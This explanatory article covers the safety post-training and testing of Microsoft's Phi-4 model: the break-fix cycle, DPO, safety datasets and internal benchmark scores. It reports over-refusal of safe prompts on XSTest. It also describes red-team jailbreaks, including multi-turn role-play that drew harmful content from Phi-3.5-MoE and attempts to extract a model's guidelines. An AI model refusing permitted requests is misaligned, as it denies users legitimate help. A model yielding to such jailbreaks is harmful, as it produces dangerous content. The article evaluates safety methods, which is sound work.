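# Safety training and testing of Microsoft's Phi-4 language model

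## Phi-4 and the safety method Microsoft carried over from Phi-3

Phi-4 is a language model that Microsoft Research released on 12 December 2024. A language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which made it small compared with the leading models of its day. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4 Model Card* (2024), the fact sheet that accompanies the download, it takes in and produces text, can handle 16,000 tokens at once, and is suited mainly to English. About 8% of its training data was multilingual, but Microsoft does not intend it for multilingual use.

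Microsoft built Phi-4 for reasoning. Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, relied heavily on synthetic text, written by other models, to teach step-by-step problem solving to a model of modest size. In December 2024, Phi-4 scored 80.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 74.6 for its teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi-3-medium is the natural comparison for Phi-4's safety as well, because it is the same size and has a similar architecture. It belongs to the series Microsoft launched in April 2024.

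Phi-4 has open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own hardware and alter them. Its MIT licence attaches almost no conditions. Safety training therefore matters more for Phi-4 than for a model offered only through a company's own website. Microsoft adds further protections to models in its own products. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists classifiers that block harmful inputs and outputs, standing instructions that steer the model, and monitoring after release. A person who downloads Phi-4 receives only the model. Microsoft strongly recommends in the model card that developers add a safety service, but they are free to ignore this advice because, as Microsoft also notes there, nothing in the card restricts the licence.

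In June 2026, Microsoft's retirement schedule for the models it hosts listed Phi-4 as generally available with no retirement date, alongside four later variants. GitHub (2025), which Microsoft owns, had by then retired the Phi-3 models from its own catalogue and pointed users of Phi-3-medium to Phi-4. Some of what Microsoft has published about the safety of "Phi 4" concerns later models that share the name. Microsoft's *Empowering innovation* (2025) announced Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal, which also processes speech and images, on 26 February 2025, and its *One year of Phi* (2025) added three reasoning versions on 30 April. By March 2026 there was also Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, an open-weight model for text and images that VentureBeat covered.

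In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a language model learns to predict text. It may then continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on prompts paired with good answers, which for dangerous requests are often refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Phi-4 went through one round of SFT and then two of DPO.

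Developers then have to check whether the training worked. In red teaming, people attack a system to find its faults before release. They may use a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model ignore its safety training. An attack may be single-turn, using one prompt, or multi-turn, using several exchanges so that the attacker can lead up to a harmful request gradually.

### Principles and oversight

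Abdin and colleagues say they developed Phi-4 in accordance with Microsoft's Responsible AI principles. Responsible AI (RAI) is the company's name for its principles, rules and tests for keeping AI systems from causing harm. Microsoft formally adopted six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft says transparency means that AI systems should be understandable, and accountability means that people should be responsible for them.

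The six principles are too general to test a model against, so Microsoft turns them into requirements in its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that it first wrote in 2019 and published in revised form in June 2022. The 2022 version applied when Phi-4 came out, along with requirements for generative AI that Microsoft had added in 2023. A newer version has since replaced it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published in September 2026, presents a "re-engineered" Standard with one chapter on developing AI and another on deploying it, plus extra requirements for particular cases such as agents. The six principles have not changed.

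Abdin and colleagues thank people from three bodies that help apply these rules in their acknowledgements. The Office of Responsible AI leads policy writing, advises teams on legal requirements and oversees sensitive uses. The AI Red Team (AIRT) attacks models and products before release. It works independently of the teams that build them, though for the same employer. Microsoft says AIRT carried out 67 operations in 2024, covering every Phi model the company released that year.

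Abdin and colleagues do not explain what the Deployment Safety Board examined in Phi-4, or whether they mean the board of that name that Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft described the joint board to the British government in 2023. The two companies had established its procedures in 2021, and it reviewed models whose capabilities crossed agreed thresholds, including GPT-4, before their release.

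### The break-fix cycle

The fullest account of how Microsoft trains Phi models for safety is a paper about Phi-4's predecessors, *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker, Portet and colleagues, July 2024). It describes how Microsoft took the three Phi-3 language models, of 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters, through repeated rounds of a "break-fix" cycle, in which the team found where a model failed, repaired it and tested it again. Each round had five stages.

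In the first stage of the method, the team modified public collections of safety examples and added new ones aimed at specific faults the red team had reported. Some of the resulting datasets contain model answers for SFT and others contain preference pairs for DPO, depending on which worked better.

In the second stage, post-training, the team mixed these datasets with its ordinary preference data and used the mixture in both SFT and DPO. This produced a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in training.

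The team then tested every checkpoint for safety and general quality, and used the results to shortlist release candidates for the red team. Training and evaluation form a smaller loop inside the larger one. The team trained several candidates on different selections of the data and compared them before the red team saw any.

The quality tests are included because a model that refused every prompt would do very well on most safety tests but be useless. On XSTest, a public benchmark of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, the final Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 26.4% of the safe ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%, respectively. Haider and colleagues give no threshold or weighting for deciding how much unhelpfulness to accept for a gain in safety. The trade-off also varies between models. On the same benchmark, Meta's Llama-3 8B refused 81.5% of the unsafe prompts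 and only 2.4% of the safe ones, better than Phi-3-medium on both counts.

The shortlisted candidates then go to the red team. For Phi-3, the team tested in English, using both single prompts and longer conversations. It played both a user who simply asks for harmful content and a somewhat more skilled attacker. It chose its harm categories from the Responsible AI Standard, and these did not necessarily match the categories in the training data. This is a strength of the design, because testing only for harms covered in training would miss any the developers had overlooked.

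In the last stage, the team uses the benchmark results and the red team's findings to list the model's weaknesses, which determine what data to prepare for the next round. Some of this takes judgement, and Haider and colleagues give the examples of whether users would trust the model or feel uncomfortable with it. After multiple rounds, the team picks the best candidate for release, again on both quality and safety. Haider and colleagues don't say how many rounds there were.

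### What the 75% figure measures

To measure the overall effect, Haider and colleagues ran a set of the red team's prompts on the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of the cycle. The amount of harmful content fell by 75% on average. They caution that the underlying percentages are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to draw out harm.

The 75% is a relative reduction, so it could describe a hypothetical fall in harmful responses from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. Neither result would show how often an ordinary user gets a harmful answer. An average reduction can also be large even if one harm category changed little.

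A more serious problem is that the red team's findings shaped the training data and its prompts then served as the test. Haider and colleagues do not report keeping any prompts out of the repairs for testing. A large fall in harmful responses to the red team's prompts is good evidence that the team fixed the faults it knew about, but it may not show how far the gain carries over to new prompts, least of all to attacks that nobody had yet tried. The paper's benchmarks are only a partial check, because the team had also used them to compare release candidates.

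Results in the same paper suggest that the protection had gaps. After Microsoft announced Phi-3.5-MoE, a multilingual successor, in August 2024, Haider and colleagues added the red team's results for it. The model usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted common jailbreaks. But role-play over several turns drew out sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages the red team tried, including English. These results do not contradict the 75% figure, which came from different models, but they suggest that resistance to familiar attacks is a poor guide to resistance in general.

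The figure also doesn't show whether repeating the cycle helps. Haider and colleagues argue that the cycle addressed many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically can. This is plausible, because a team has to find a fault before it can write training data to correct it. But they compared models with safety training to models without it. One thorough round might have achieved most of the reduction or little of it, and finding out would require comparing one round with several.

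### The record for Phi-4

Abdin and colleagues describe their own approach more briefly, as safety alignment in post-training, red teaming, and automated tests across dozens of harm categories. The term "break-fix" appears only in their reference list, in the title of the Phi-3 paper, which they cite for details of the benchmark prompts and the evaluation framework. On its face, that citation covers only the third stage of the cycle.

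Other details point to a closer relationship. The red team found several risky behaviours in Phi-4, and the developers responded with further rounds of safety training, so testing did feed back into training. The developers also used the same two public preference datasets as the Phi-3 team. They thank six red-team members by name, five of whom also contributed to the Phi-3 paper. However, none of the twelve people on the Phi-3 paper's model team is an author of the Phi-4 report. Author lists and acknowledgements are an imperfect record of who did the work, but they show continuity of staff only in the red team.

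| | Phi-3, from Haider and colleagues | Phi-4, from Abdin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Five stages in repeated rounds | Training, automated tests and red teaming, then more training on the red team's findings |
| Safety data in both SFT and DPO | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of release candidates | Safety and quality tests on every checkpoint, then red teaming | No description |
| Number of rounds | More than one, no count | More than one, no count |
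| Refusals of safe prompts | 12.4% to 26.4% on XSTest | No figure |
| Effect of the safety training | 75% average fall on red-team prompts | No before-and-after figure |

In June 2025, Microsoft wrote that the team had followed the break-fix framework for each Phi release of 2024 and early 2025, which is direct evidence that Phi-4 went through some version of the cycle. The details are less useful because Microsoft discusses the Phi-4 models together and focuses mostly on the multimodal one. The red teaming it describes under "Phi 4" covered speech and audio in eight languages, but the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 accepts only text. Microsoft reports significant safety gains over earlier releases in text and vision but gives no numbers for them. It also repeats the 75% figure, this time without mentioning that the prompts came from the red team, and attributes the reduction to the Phi-3 models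 alone.

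## Safety data in Phi-4's fine-tuning

Microsoft put safety examples into all three rounds of Phi-4's post-training. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) round used about 8 billion tokens of data covering maths, coding, reasoning, conversation, safety and "model identity". The whole mix was equal to less than 0.1% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used in pretraining.

Abdin and colleagues took the SFT prompts from public datasets and synthetic data, generated several answers to each, and used a language model to pick the best. They don't give the criteria for choosing or say how many of the 8 billion SFT tokens concerned safety. The SFT data covered 40 languages, but it is unclear whether the safety data did too.

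### How DPO learns from a pair of answers

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older approach, developers train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra that lets DPO skip the reward model. Suppose every answer has a reward, and developers want a model that earns high rewards without drifting far from a reference model, usually the model before DPO. The ideal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drift.

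Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of probabilities. It equals β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the standard model of preferences, the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. The remaining formula is the DPO loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

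$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

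Take a dangerous request for which the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected answer complies. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Now suppose training moves the refusal's log-ratio to +2, making the refusal about seven times as likely as before, and the harmful answer's to −3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The difference is 5. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.474. (The value of 0.1 is only for illustration, as Abdin and colleagues don't report theirs.)

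A low DPO loss does not guarantee that the model will refuse. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.474, even though the refusal would be less likely than before training. The log-ratios also measure change from the reference model, so a harmful answer that was very likely at the start may still appear sometimes after its probability falls sharply.

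### The share of safety pairs

Most of the pairs in the first DPO round came from pivotal token search, a technique that Abdin and colleagues introduced with Phi-4. In a long solution, a few tokens can largely determine whether the final answer is right. To find them, the team had a model complete a solution many times from different points and checked how often it succeeded. Where one token changed the success rate sharply, they paired a single good token with a single bad one. In one algebra problem, the model succeeded more often when it started to cross-multiply than when it started to multiply both sides by the denominators, although both methods are valid.

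The search requires answers that can be checked automatically, which is possible for maths, code and many factual questions but not for most dangerous requests. The team presumably made this round's safety pairs another way, but they do not describe it.

The second round used whole answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 responded to each prompt, and GPT-4o then judged the responses in pairs, scoring each from 1 to 5 on accuracy, style and detail. The preferred answer had the higher accuracy score or the higher average of all three scores.

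| | Round one: pivotal tokens | Round two: whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown + safety" pairs | 3,000 | 43,842 |
| All pairs | 250,297 | 841,842 |
| Share | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| Largest group | 132,859 multiple-choice pairs | 532,000 pairs labelled by accuracy |

"Unknown" appears to mean questions the model cannot answer. Abdin and colleagues only count these hallucination pairs together with the safety pairs, so the percentages are upper limits on the share of safety data, and the true figures could be much lower.

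A small share of safety data may still be enough. Federico Bianchi and colleagues, whose work influenced Phi-4's data, found that a Llama model could become substantially safer when just 3% of its fine-tuning examples were about safety. They also found that too much safety data led models to refuse harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. Their experiments used SFT rather than DPO, so the 3% figure is not a target for Phi-4.

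The labelling of the pairs is more concerning, because GPT-4o, as judge, was prompted to look for factual, logical and stylistic faults but not for harm. Some of the second round's prompts concerned safety, and a clear, accurate and detailed answer to a dangerous question could have outscored a refusal. It is unknown whether this happened. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo refuse many such requests, so there may often have been no harmful answer to prefer. The "unknown + safety" pairs also have their own row in the data table, separate from those labelled by accuracy or overall score, so the team may have labelled them by different rules.

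### Where the safety data came from

Abdin and colleagues name two public sources for Phi-4's safety data. One is a dataset of human preferences that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. Crowd workers talked with language models and repeatedly chose between two replies. In some conversations they asked for help with a task, and in others they tried to provoke harmful replies, so the dataset has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness.

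The other is *BeaverTails* (2023), by Jiaming Ji and colleagues. It consists of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, along with responses to them. People judged each response's helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) explains. The two can conflict, which matters for DPO because each pair can have only one winner. Detailed instructions for a crime, for example, may be both the more helpful answer and the more harmful one. Abdin and colleagues do not explain how they settled such cases.

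Microsoft modified the public data in ways "inspired by" Bianchi and colleagues, but gave no details. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes the process for the earlier Phi-3 models more specifically. Microsoft used Bianchi and colleagues' method of converting prompts into instructions, so that "How would someone do this?" might become "Explain how to do this". This helps because a model that has learned to refuse a question may still obey the equivalent command. Microsoft also replaced answers in the public datasets with new ones from GPT-4. That probably improved the writing, but people had compared the original answers, so their judgements may not apply to the new ones.

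The remaining safety data came from Microsoft. Abdin and colleagues say only that it consisted of several in-house datasets addressing the company's harm categories. Microsoft may well have built them from red-team reports, as it did for Phi-3, but no published source confirms this.

### Training the model to admit ignorance

The hallucination data is much better documented. Without it, according to Abdin and colleagues, Phi-4 would almost never respond that it didn't have an answer. For example, it would invent a plausible answer when asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player. The data was meant to train Phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly, which is different from refusing dangerous requests.

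The team started with trivia questions from sources such as TriviaQA, a public dataset, and ran Phi-4 on each one several times to estimate how often it was right. GPT-4o then produced four items per question:

- a correct answer
- a refusal to answer
- a "bogus" version of the question that sounds real but has no known answer
- a refusal to answer the bogus version

GPT-4o might make a bogus question by changing a name, date or place. For example, it could replace Amelia Earhart with an invented person, Edgar Greenwood, in the question "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?"

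For SFT, the team paired a question with its correct answer if Phi-4 usually got it right, and with a refusal if Phi-4 usually got it wrong. They paired every bogus question with a refusal. For DPO, they ranked the correct answer above a refusal if Phi-4 was sometimes right, and a refusal above a wrong answer if it was sometimes wrong. A question with mixed results could produce both kinds of pair, teaching the model to prefer a correct answer, then a refusal, then a wrong answer. The DPO pairs used only the first five tokens of each response, presumably because these are usually enough to tell whether the model will answer.

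This method bases refusals on which questions Phi-4 itself can answer. Training the model to refuse a fixed list of hard questions would teach it to decline some that it could answer and to guess at others that it couldn't.

The improvement is easy to miss in Phi-4's benchmark scores. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, and its main score, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Abdin and colleagues give the example of a model that always guesses and gets 6% right and 94% wrong, for a score of 6%. After training, the model might get 3% right and 3% wrong and decline the other 94%. Its score would fall to 5.6% because it gives fewer correct answers, even though it also gives far fewer false ones.

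Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA in December 2024, against 7.6 for Phi-3-medium. Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-4 scored higher before post-training than after it, and that it left more questions unanswered as post-training went on. These findings suggest that much of the drop came from declining to guess, though the model may also know less.

Even after this training, Phi-4 sometimes invents a biography when asked "Who is X?", where X is a plausible human name. This is notable because many of the bogus questions may also have contained made-up names. The training seems to have made the model more cautious about trivia than about this simpler form of question. Abdin and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's limited size. They expect access to a search engine to reduce factual errors but not eliminate them.

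### The missing test of the safety data

Abdin and colleagues measured what each stage of post-training contributed to Phi-4's abilities by comparing the model after SFT, after the first DPO round, after the second DPO round alone, and after both. On ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, the score rose from 56.7 after SFT to 75.4 after both rounds. None of the twelve benchmarks in this comparison tests responses to dangerous requests. The comparison also removed whole DPO rounds, not just the safety data in them. Measuring the effect of that data would require training the model with and without it, then comparing how often each version gives harmful answers and refuses safe prompts.

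It is also unclear how the extra safety training that followed red teaming fits the stated recipe of one SFT round and two DPO rounds. The developers may have repeated the whole recipe with new data or added training at the end. The published pair counts may therefore leave out the data written in response to the red team.

The closest thing to the missing comparison is in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, April 2025). To train a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, the team tried starting from the finished Phi-4 and from a version saved before its post-training. The two resulting models did about equally well on reasoning, but the one built on the finished Phi-4 did slightly better on automated safety tests. The team credited Phi-4's earlier safety training for this and chose the finished Phi-4 as their starting point. This is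 some evidence that the safety training had a lasting effect. The size of the original effect remains unclear, because the team gives no figures and the later fine-tuning could have weakened it.

### Safety data in later Phi-4 models

For Phi-4-reasoning, the same team took safety prompts from Phi-4's data and another source, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write new answers that included its reasoning. They gave o3-mini detailed safety guidelines with each prompt, then removed the guidelines before training so that Phi-4-reasoning would learn to follow them without being given them. This worked imperfectly, as the model tends to repeat versions of the guidelines in its reasoning, which anyone running the open-weight model can read. A second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had additional reinforcement learning on maths problems only, with no safety examples.

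Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, stayed closer to the Phi-3 method. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) cites the same public datasets as for Phi-4 and describes adding data in response to red-team feedback. The main change was translating the safety data with GPT-4o-mini to cover eight languages, including English. On Microsoft's tests in early 2025, harmful content appeared in 3.9% of Phi-4-mini's responses across those languages, down from 6.3% for Phi-3.5-mini. In English alone, the rate fell only from 4% to 3.75%. This is consistent with the translations having helped, though the two models also differed in other ways. For Phi-4-multimodal, Microsoft turned the text safety data into synthetic speech but did not train the model against jailbreaks specific to audio.

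In a later data summary for the original Phi-4, last updated on 24 November 2025, Microsoft (2025) confirms that it used public and synthetic data, but names no dataset and does not mention safety data. It describes the chat data as reflecting preferences about instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but does not mention harmlessness. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin assesses such summaries against the European Union's template for disclosing training data. AIAL's *Phi-4* (2026) gave this one a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, partly because Microsoft had not listed the large public datasets it used.

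## Phi-4's scores on Microsoft's Responsible AI benchmark

Abdin and colleagues published one table of safety scores for Phi-4. The scores come from an internal Microsoft benchmark in which one language model plays a user, the model under test replies, and a language model rates the conversation for harm. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI Applications* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which Microsoft also used for Phi-3.

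### How the simulated conversations work

Experts on each kind of harm first write templates for the simulated user, each with a situation, a goal and blanks for details. In one harmless example, a user named John searches the web with a chatbot, mentions a topic he has read about and asks for more information. A program fills the blanks in many ways, and the language model playing John writes his messages as the conversation goes along. This lets Microsoft run far more conversations than people could write by hand, though a simulated user may not behave like a real one.

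The experts also write a guide for the judge, with a definition of the harm, scored examples and a rule for what counts as a defect. The judge writes its reasoning and a score for each conversation. Magooda and colleagues found that the judge sometimes gave the same conversation different scores, so they had it repeat the scoring, for example five or seven times, and kept the most common score.

For Phi-4, GPT-4o was both the simulated user and the judge. The conversations fell into five categories:

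- Grounding: the user asks about information supplied in the prompt, and the judge rates how far the answer rests on it.
- Third-party content: the user asks for protected text from books, news, recipes or songs.
- Harmful continuation: the user asks the model to produce hateful, sexual or violent content, or content about self-harm.
- Harmful summarization: the user asks for a summary of such content.
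- Jailbreak: the user tries to get around the safety training on seven topics, which range from revealing 100 words of the model's guidelines to child grooming and step-by-step illegal advice.

Grounding scores run from 0 to 5, and higher is better. In the other categories, the judge rates severity from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm). The defect rate DR-x is the share of conversations with a severity of x or more.

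Suppose ten conversations have severities of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6. Four are 1 or higher, so DR-1 is 40%. Two are 3 or higher, so DR-3 is 20%. If the 6 were a 3, neither rate would change, even though that conversation would be much less harmful. Microsoft used DR-1 for third-party content and jailbreaks but DR-3 for continuation and summarization, so equal rates in two categories need not mean equal harm.

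### Agreement between the judge and people

Magooda and colleagues compared GPT-4's grounding scores with people's scores for 266 answers, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores matched exactly for 60% of answers and came within one point for 80.5%. Two raters scoring at random would match 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. GPT-4 clearly did better than that, but it is hard to say how good 60% agreement is because the team had not measured how often people agreed with each other.

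The team says it makes such comparisons for every type of harm, but it published figures only for grounding, so the severity scale used for the other four Phi-4 scores has no published agreement rate. GPT-4o assigned those four scores, whereas the 2023 check used a different judge.

Magooda and colleagues also warn that defect rates are relative. They are useful for comparing systems on the same test material, but they don't estimate how often a model causes harm in ordinary use. Even a rate of 0% would mean only that the model had passed these tests.

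### Phi-4's results

These are the scores that Abdin and colleagues published in December 2024. The defect rates are proportions, so 0.121 means 12.1%.

| Model | Grounding (higher is better) | Third-party content, DR-1 | Harmful continuation, DR-3 | Harmful summarization, DR-3 | Jailbreak, DR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 4.469 | 0.26 | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 4.701 | 0.253 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.107 |
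| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 4.787 | 0.251 | 0.01 | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4.065 | 0.562 | 0.026 | 0.223 | 0.156 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 4.692 | 0.399 | 0.018 | 0.16 | 0.153 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.672 | 0.373 | 0.013 | 0.082 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.32 | 0.383 | 0.013 | 0.103 | 0.114 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 4.619 | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.102 | 0.073 |

Phi-4 has the best scores for third-party content and jailbreaks. It comes second on harmful summarization, fifth of eight on grounding and last on harmful continuation.

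Phi-4 improved most on third-party content, where its rate is less than half that of Phi-3-medium. Safety training may not explain all of the improvement, because a model can only reproduce a song or news story that it has memorised. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on a larger share of synthetic text than it used for earlier Phi models, so Phi-4 may have memorised less protected text.

Phi-4's jailbreak rate is about a third lower than Phi-3-medium's, but the rate combines seven very different topics. When Magooda and colleagues tested three unnamed models in 2023, attempts to extract the models' guidelines succeeded 51.5% to 79.4% of the time, compared with only about 4% for attempts at illegal persuasion. If the seven topics had equal weight, a 50% success rate on guidelines and 0% on the other six would produce an overall rate of 7.1%, almost as high as Phi-4's 7.3%. Phi-4's lower rate could therefore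 reflect fewer leaked guidelines, fewer cases of dangerous advice or both.

Harmful continuation is the most direct of the five tests, since the user simply asks for harmful material. Phi-4's rate of 3.6% is low, but it is more than three times Phi-3-medium's 1.0% and also higher than Mistral 7B v0.1's 2.6%. Mistral 7B is a weak standard for comparison, since *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports that it refused just 4% of the unsafe prompts on XSTest, the public test of refusals.

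The choice of comparison models also makes Phi-4 look somewhat better. The comparison leaves out Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft had released four months earlier. Phi-4's rate for third-party content was 12.1%, between the 10.5% and 15.2% published for Phi-3.5-MoE in two different papers. The comparison also leaves out GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which the Phi-4 report includes when it compares capabilities.

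### The claim of mitigation "across all dimensions"

Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that Phi-4 still has problems with bias, inappropriate content and safety. They say that careful data selection, post-training and red teaming mitigated these issues "across all dimensions" but did not fully resolve them.

The claim may be true if it means that Phi-4 is safer than it would have been without safety training, but nobody outside Microsoft can check that without published before-and-after scores. If it means that Phi-4 is safer than Phi-3, it conflicts with the table in the "Phi-4 Technical Report", where all three Phi-3 models have lower rates of harmful continuation than Phi-4.

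The wording also predates Phi-4. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) states in a nearly identical sentence that the same set of measures "significantly mitigates these issues across all dimensions". The Phi-4 version drops "significantly" but otherwise appears to be carried over from the earlier report, so it is weak evidence about Phi-4's own results.

### Signs that Microsoft reused older scores

Most of the comparison scores seem to come from earlier work on Phi-3. For five of the seven older models, all four defect rates match those in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* to three decimal places. The exceptions are Mistral 7B v0.2, which is not in that paper, and Phi-3-mini.

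The grounding scores also match once converted. Haider and colleagues reported "ungroundedness" on a scale from 0 (fully grounded) to 4 (ungrounded). Subtracting their figures from 5 gives the Phi-4 report's grounding scores for the same five models.

| | Phi-3-medium, Phi-3 paper | Phi-3-medium, Phi-4 report | Phi-3-mini, Phi-3 paper | Phi-3-mini, Phi-4 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding (5 minus ungroundedness in the Phi-3 paper) | 4.787 | 4.787 | 4.397 | 4.469 |
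| Third-party content | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.240 | 0.26 |
| Harmful continuation | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Harmful summarization | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Jailbreak | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.123 | 0.117 |

Running the benchmark again would almost certainly have changed some of these figures, because the simulated user and the judge vary between runs. Phi-3-mini's scores may differ because Microsoft tested the model again. Microsoft's *Phi 3 mini 4k Instruct* (2024) describes a June 2024 update that used additional post-training data, but no source confirms that the update explains the new scores.

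The reuse matters because the test had changed. According to *Phi-3 Technical Report*, GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the responses for Phi-3. Abdin and colleagues name GPT-4o for both roles for Phi-4. If both descriptions are accurate and the scores are old, Phi-4 had a different simulated user and judge from most of the models it was compared with. That would break the condition Magooda and colleagues set for a fair comparison. The reuse is an inference from the matching numbers, and Microsoft may have an unpublished explanation.

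Changing the judge can change a model's score considerably. In the report on Phi-4-reasoning, Abdin and colleagues gave Phi-4 a score of 68.1 on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, down from 75.4 in the original Phi-4 report. They attributed the difference to a change of judge. GPT-4o's score fell by a similar amount, from 75.6 to 69.0, so the two models remained close. Comparing Phi-4's new score with GPT-4o's old one would make the gap between them look much larger than it was.

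Phi-4's poor result on harmful continuation may have a similar explanation. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reported a rate of 0.6% for Phi-3.5-mini on that test. In early 2025, the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* gave the same model a rate of 4% on a newer test of English conversations, which covered the same four kinds of harm and used GPT-4o as simulator and judge. All six models in that comparison scored between 3.75% and 5%, so Phi-4's 3.6% would have been typical there. The two tests may define a defect differently, and it is unclear which one Phi-4's test resembles more. Still, Phi-4 may have come last partly or wholly because its test was harsher.

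The same doubt applies to Phi-4's best results. Its lead on jailbreaks and third-party content would understate its improvement if GPT-4o was also harsher in those categories, and exaggerate it if GPT-4o was more lenient. GPT-4o may also have favoured Phi-4 in particular, since it had judged many of the answer pairs used in Phi-4's training. Abdin and colleagues found that training on those pairs was especially helpful on ArenaHard, which also relied on a GPT-4 judge. Running all eight models through the same version of the test would settle most of these questions.

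### Sample sizes and chance

Abdin and colleagues do not say how many conversations they ran or give any margins of error. If Phi-3-small's rate of 0.003 on harmful continuation is a simple share of conversations, its test included at least 286 of them, because one defect in any smaller number would round to 0.004 or more. With 300 conversations per model, Phi-4 would have had about 11 defects and Phi-3-medium 3. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty.

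Phi-4's second place on harmful summarization means very little, because its rate is only 0.001 lower than Gemma's. Microsoft's *Generate adversarial simulations for safety evaluation*, the documentation for a public version of its simulator, sets a maximum of 525 summarization tests. If Microsoft used that many for Phi-4, the difference would be about half a conversation. The margin of error on Phi-4's rate would be about 2.6 percentage points either way, a range that includes the rates of all three Phi-3 models, Gemma and Llama-3.

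Scores for the same model can also differ between Microsoft publications. The two rates for Phi-3.5-MoE on third-party content, 10.5% and 15.2%, are nearly 5 points apart, while its two jailbreak rates, 10.6% and 11.0%, are much closer. Neither paper explains the differences, which could come from random variation or from changes to the model or the test. Phi-4's 13-point lead over Phi-3-medium on third-party content is much larger than these differences, so it is probably real unless the change of judge caused it.

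### The missing public benchmarks

Haider and colleagues also ran the public benchmarks XSTest, DecodingTrust and ToxiGen on the Phi-3 models. DecodingTrust covers risks such as bias, privacy and unfairness, mostly by testing whether a model recognises them. ToxiGen tests whether a model can detect hateful statements, including subtle ones. None of the three appears in the original Phi-4 report. Microsoft's model card for Phi-4 mentions "multiple open-source safety benchmarks" but doesn't name them or give results.

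XSTest is the most serious omission, because refusing more often can lower all four defect rates. Phi-4 could therefore have achieved its good results on jailbreaks and third-party content by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, and Microsoft has published nothing that would rule this out. Phi-4-mini refused 20.8% of safe prompts in early 2025, but results for other Phi models are a poor substitute because the rates for the three Phi-3 models had varied widely.

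### Safety scores in later reports

According to the report on Phi-4-reasoning, Phi-4 correctly classified 72.6% of the toxic statements and 90.0% of the neutral ones on ToxiGen. It therefore missed more than a quarter of the toxic statements, which is a drawback for content filtering. Phi-4-reasoning caught 86.7% of the toxic statements but wrongly flagged more neutral ones. The Phi-3 paper by Haider and colleagues gives Phi-3-medium an overall score of 85.5%, but it does not separate the two kinds of statement, and the set-up may have differed. ToxiGen does not measure how often a model writes hateful text itself.

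In the same report, the team found a "minor regression" in Phi-4-reasoning compared with Phi-4 in the simulated conversations, but gave no figures for either model. The team cautions that judges can mistake harmless passages in a long chain of reasoning for safety failures, so part of the regression may not be real.

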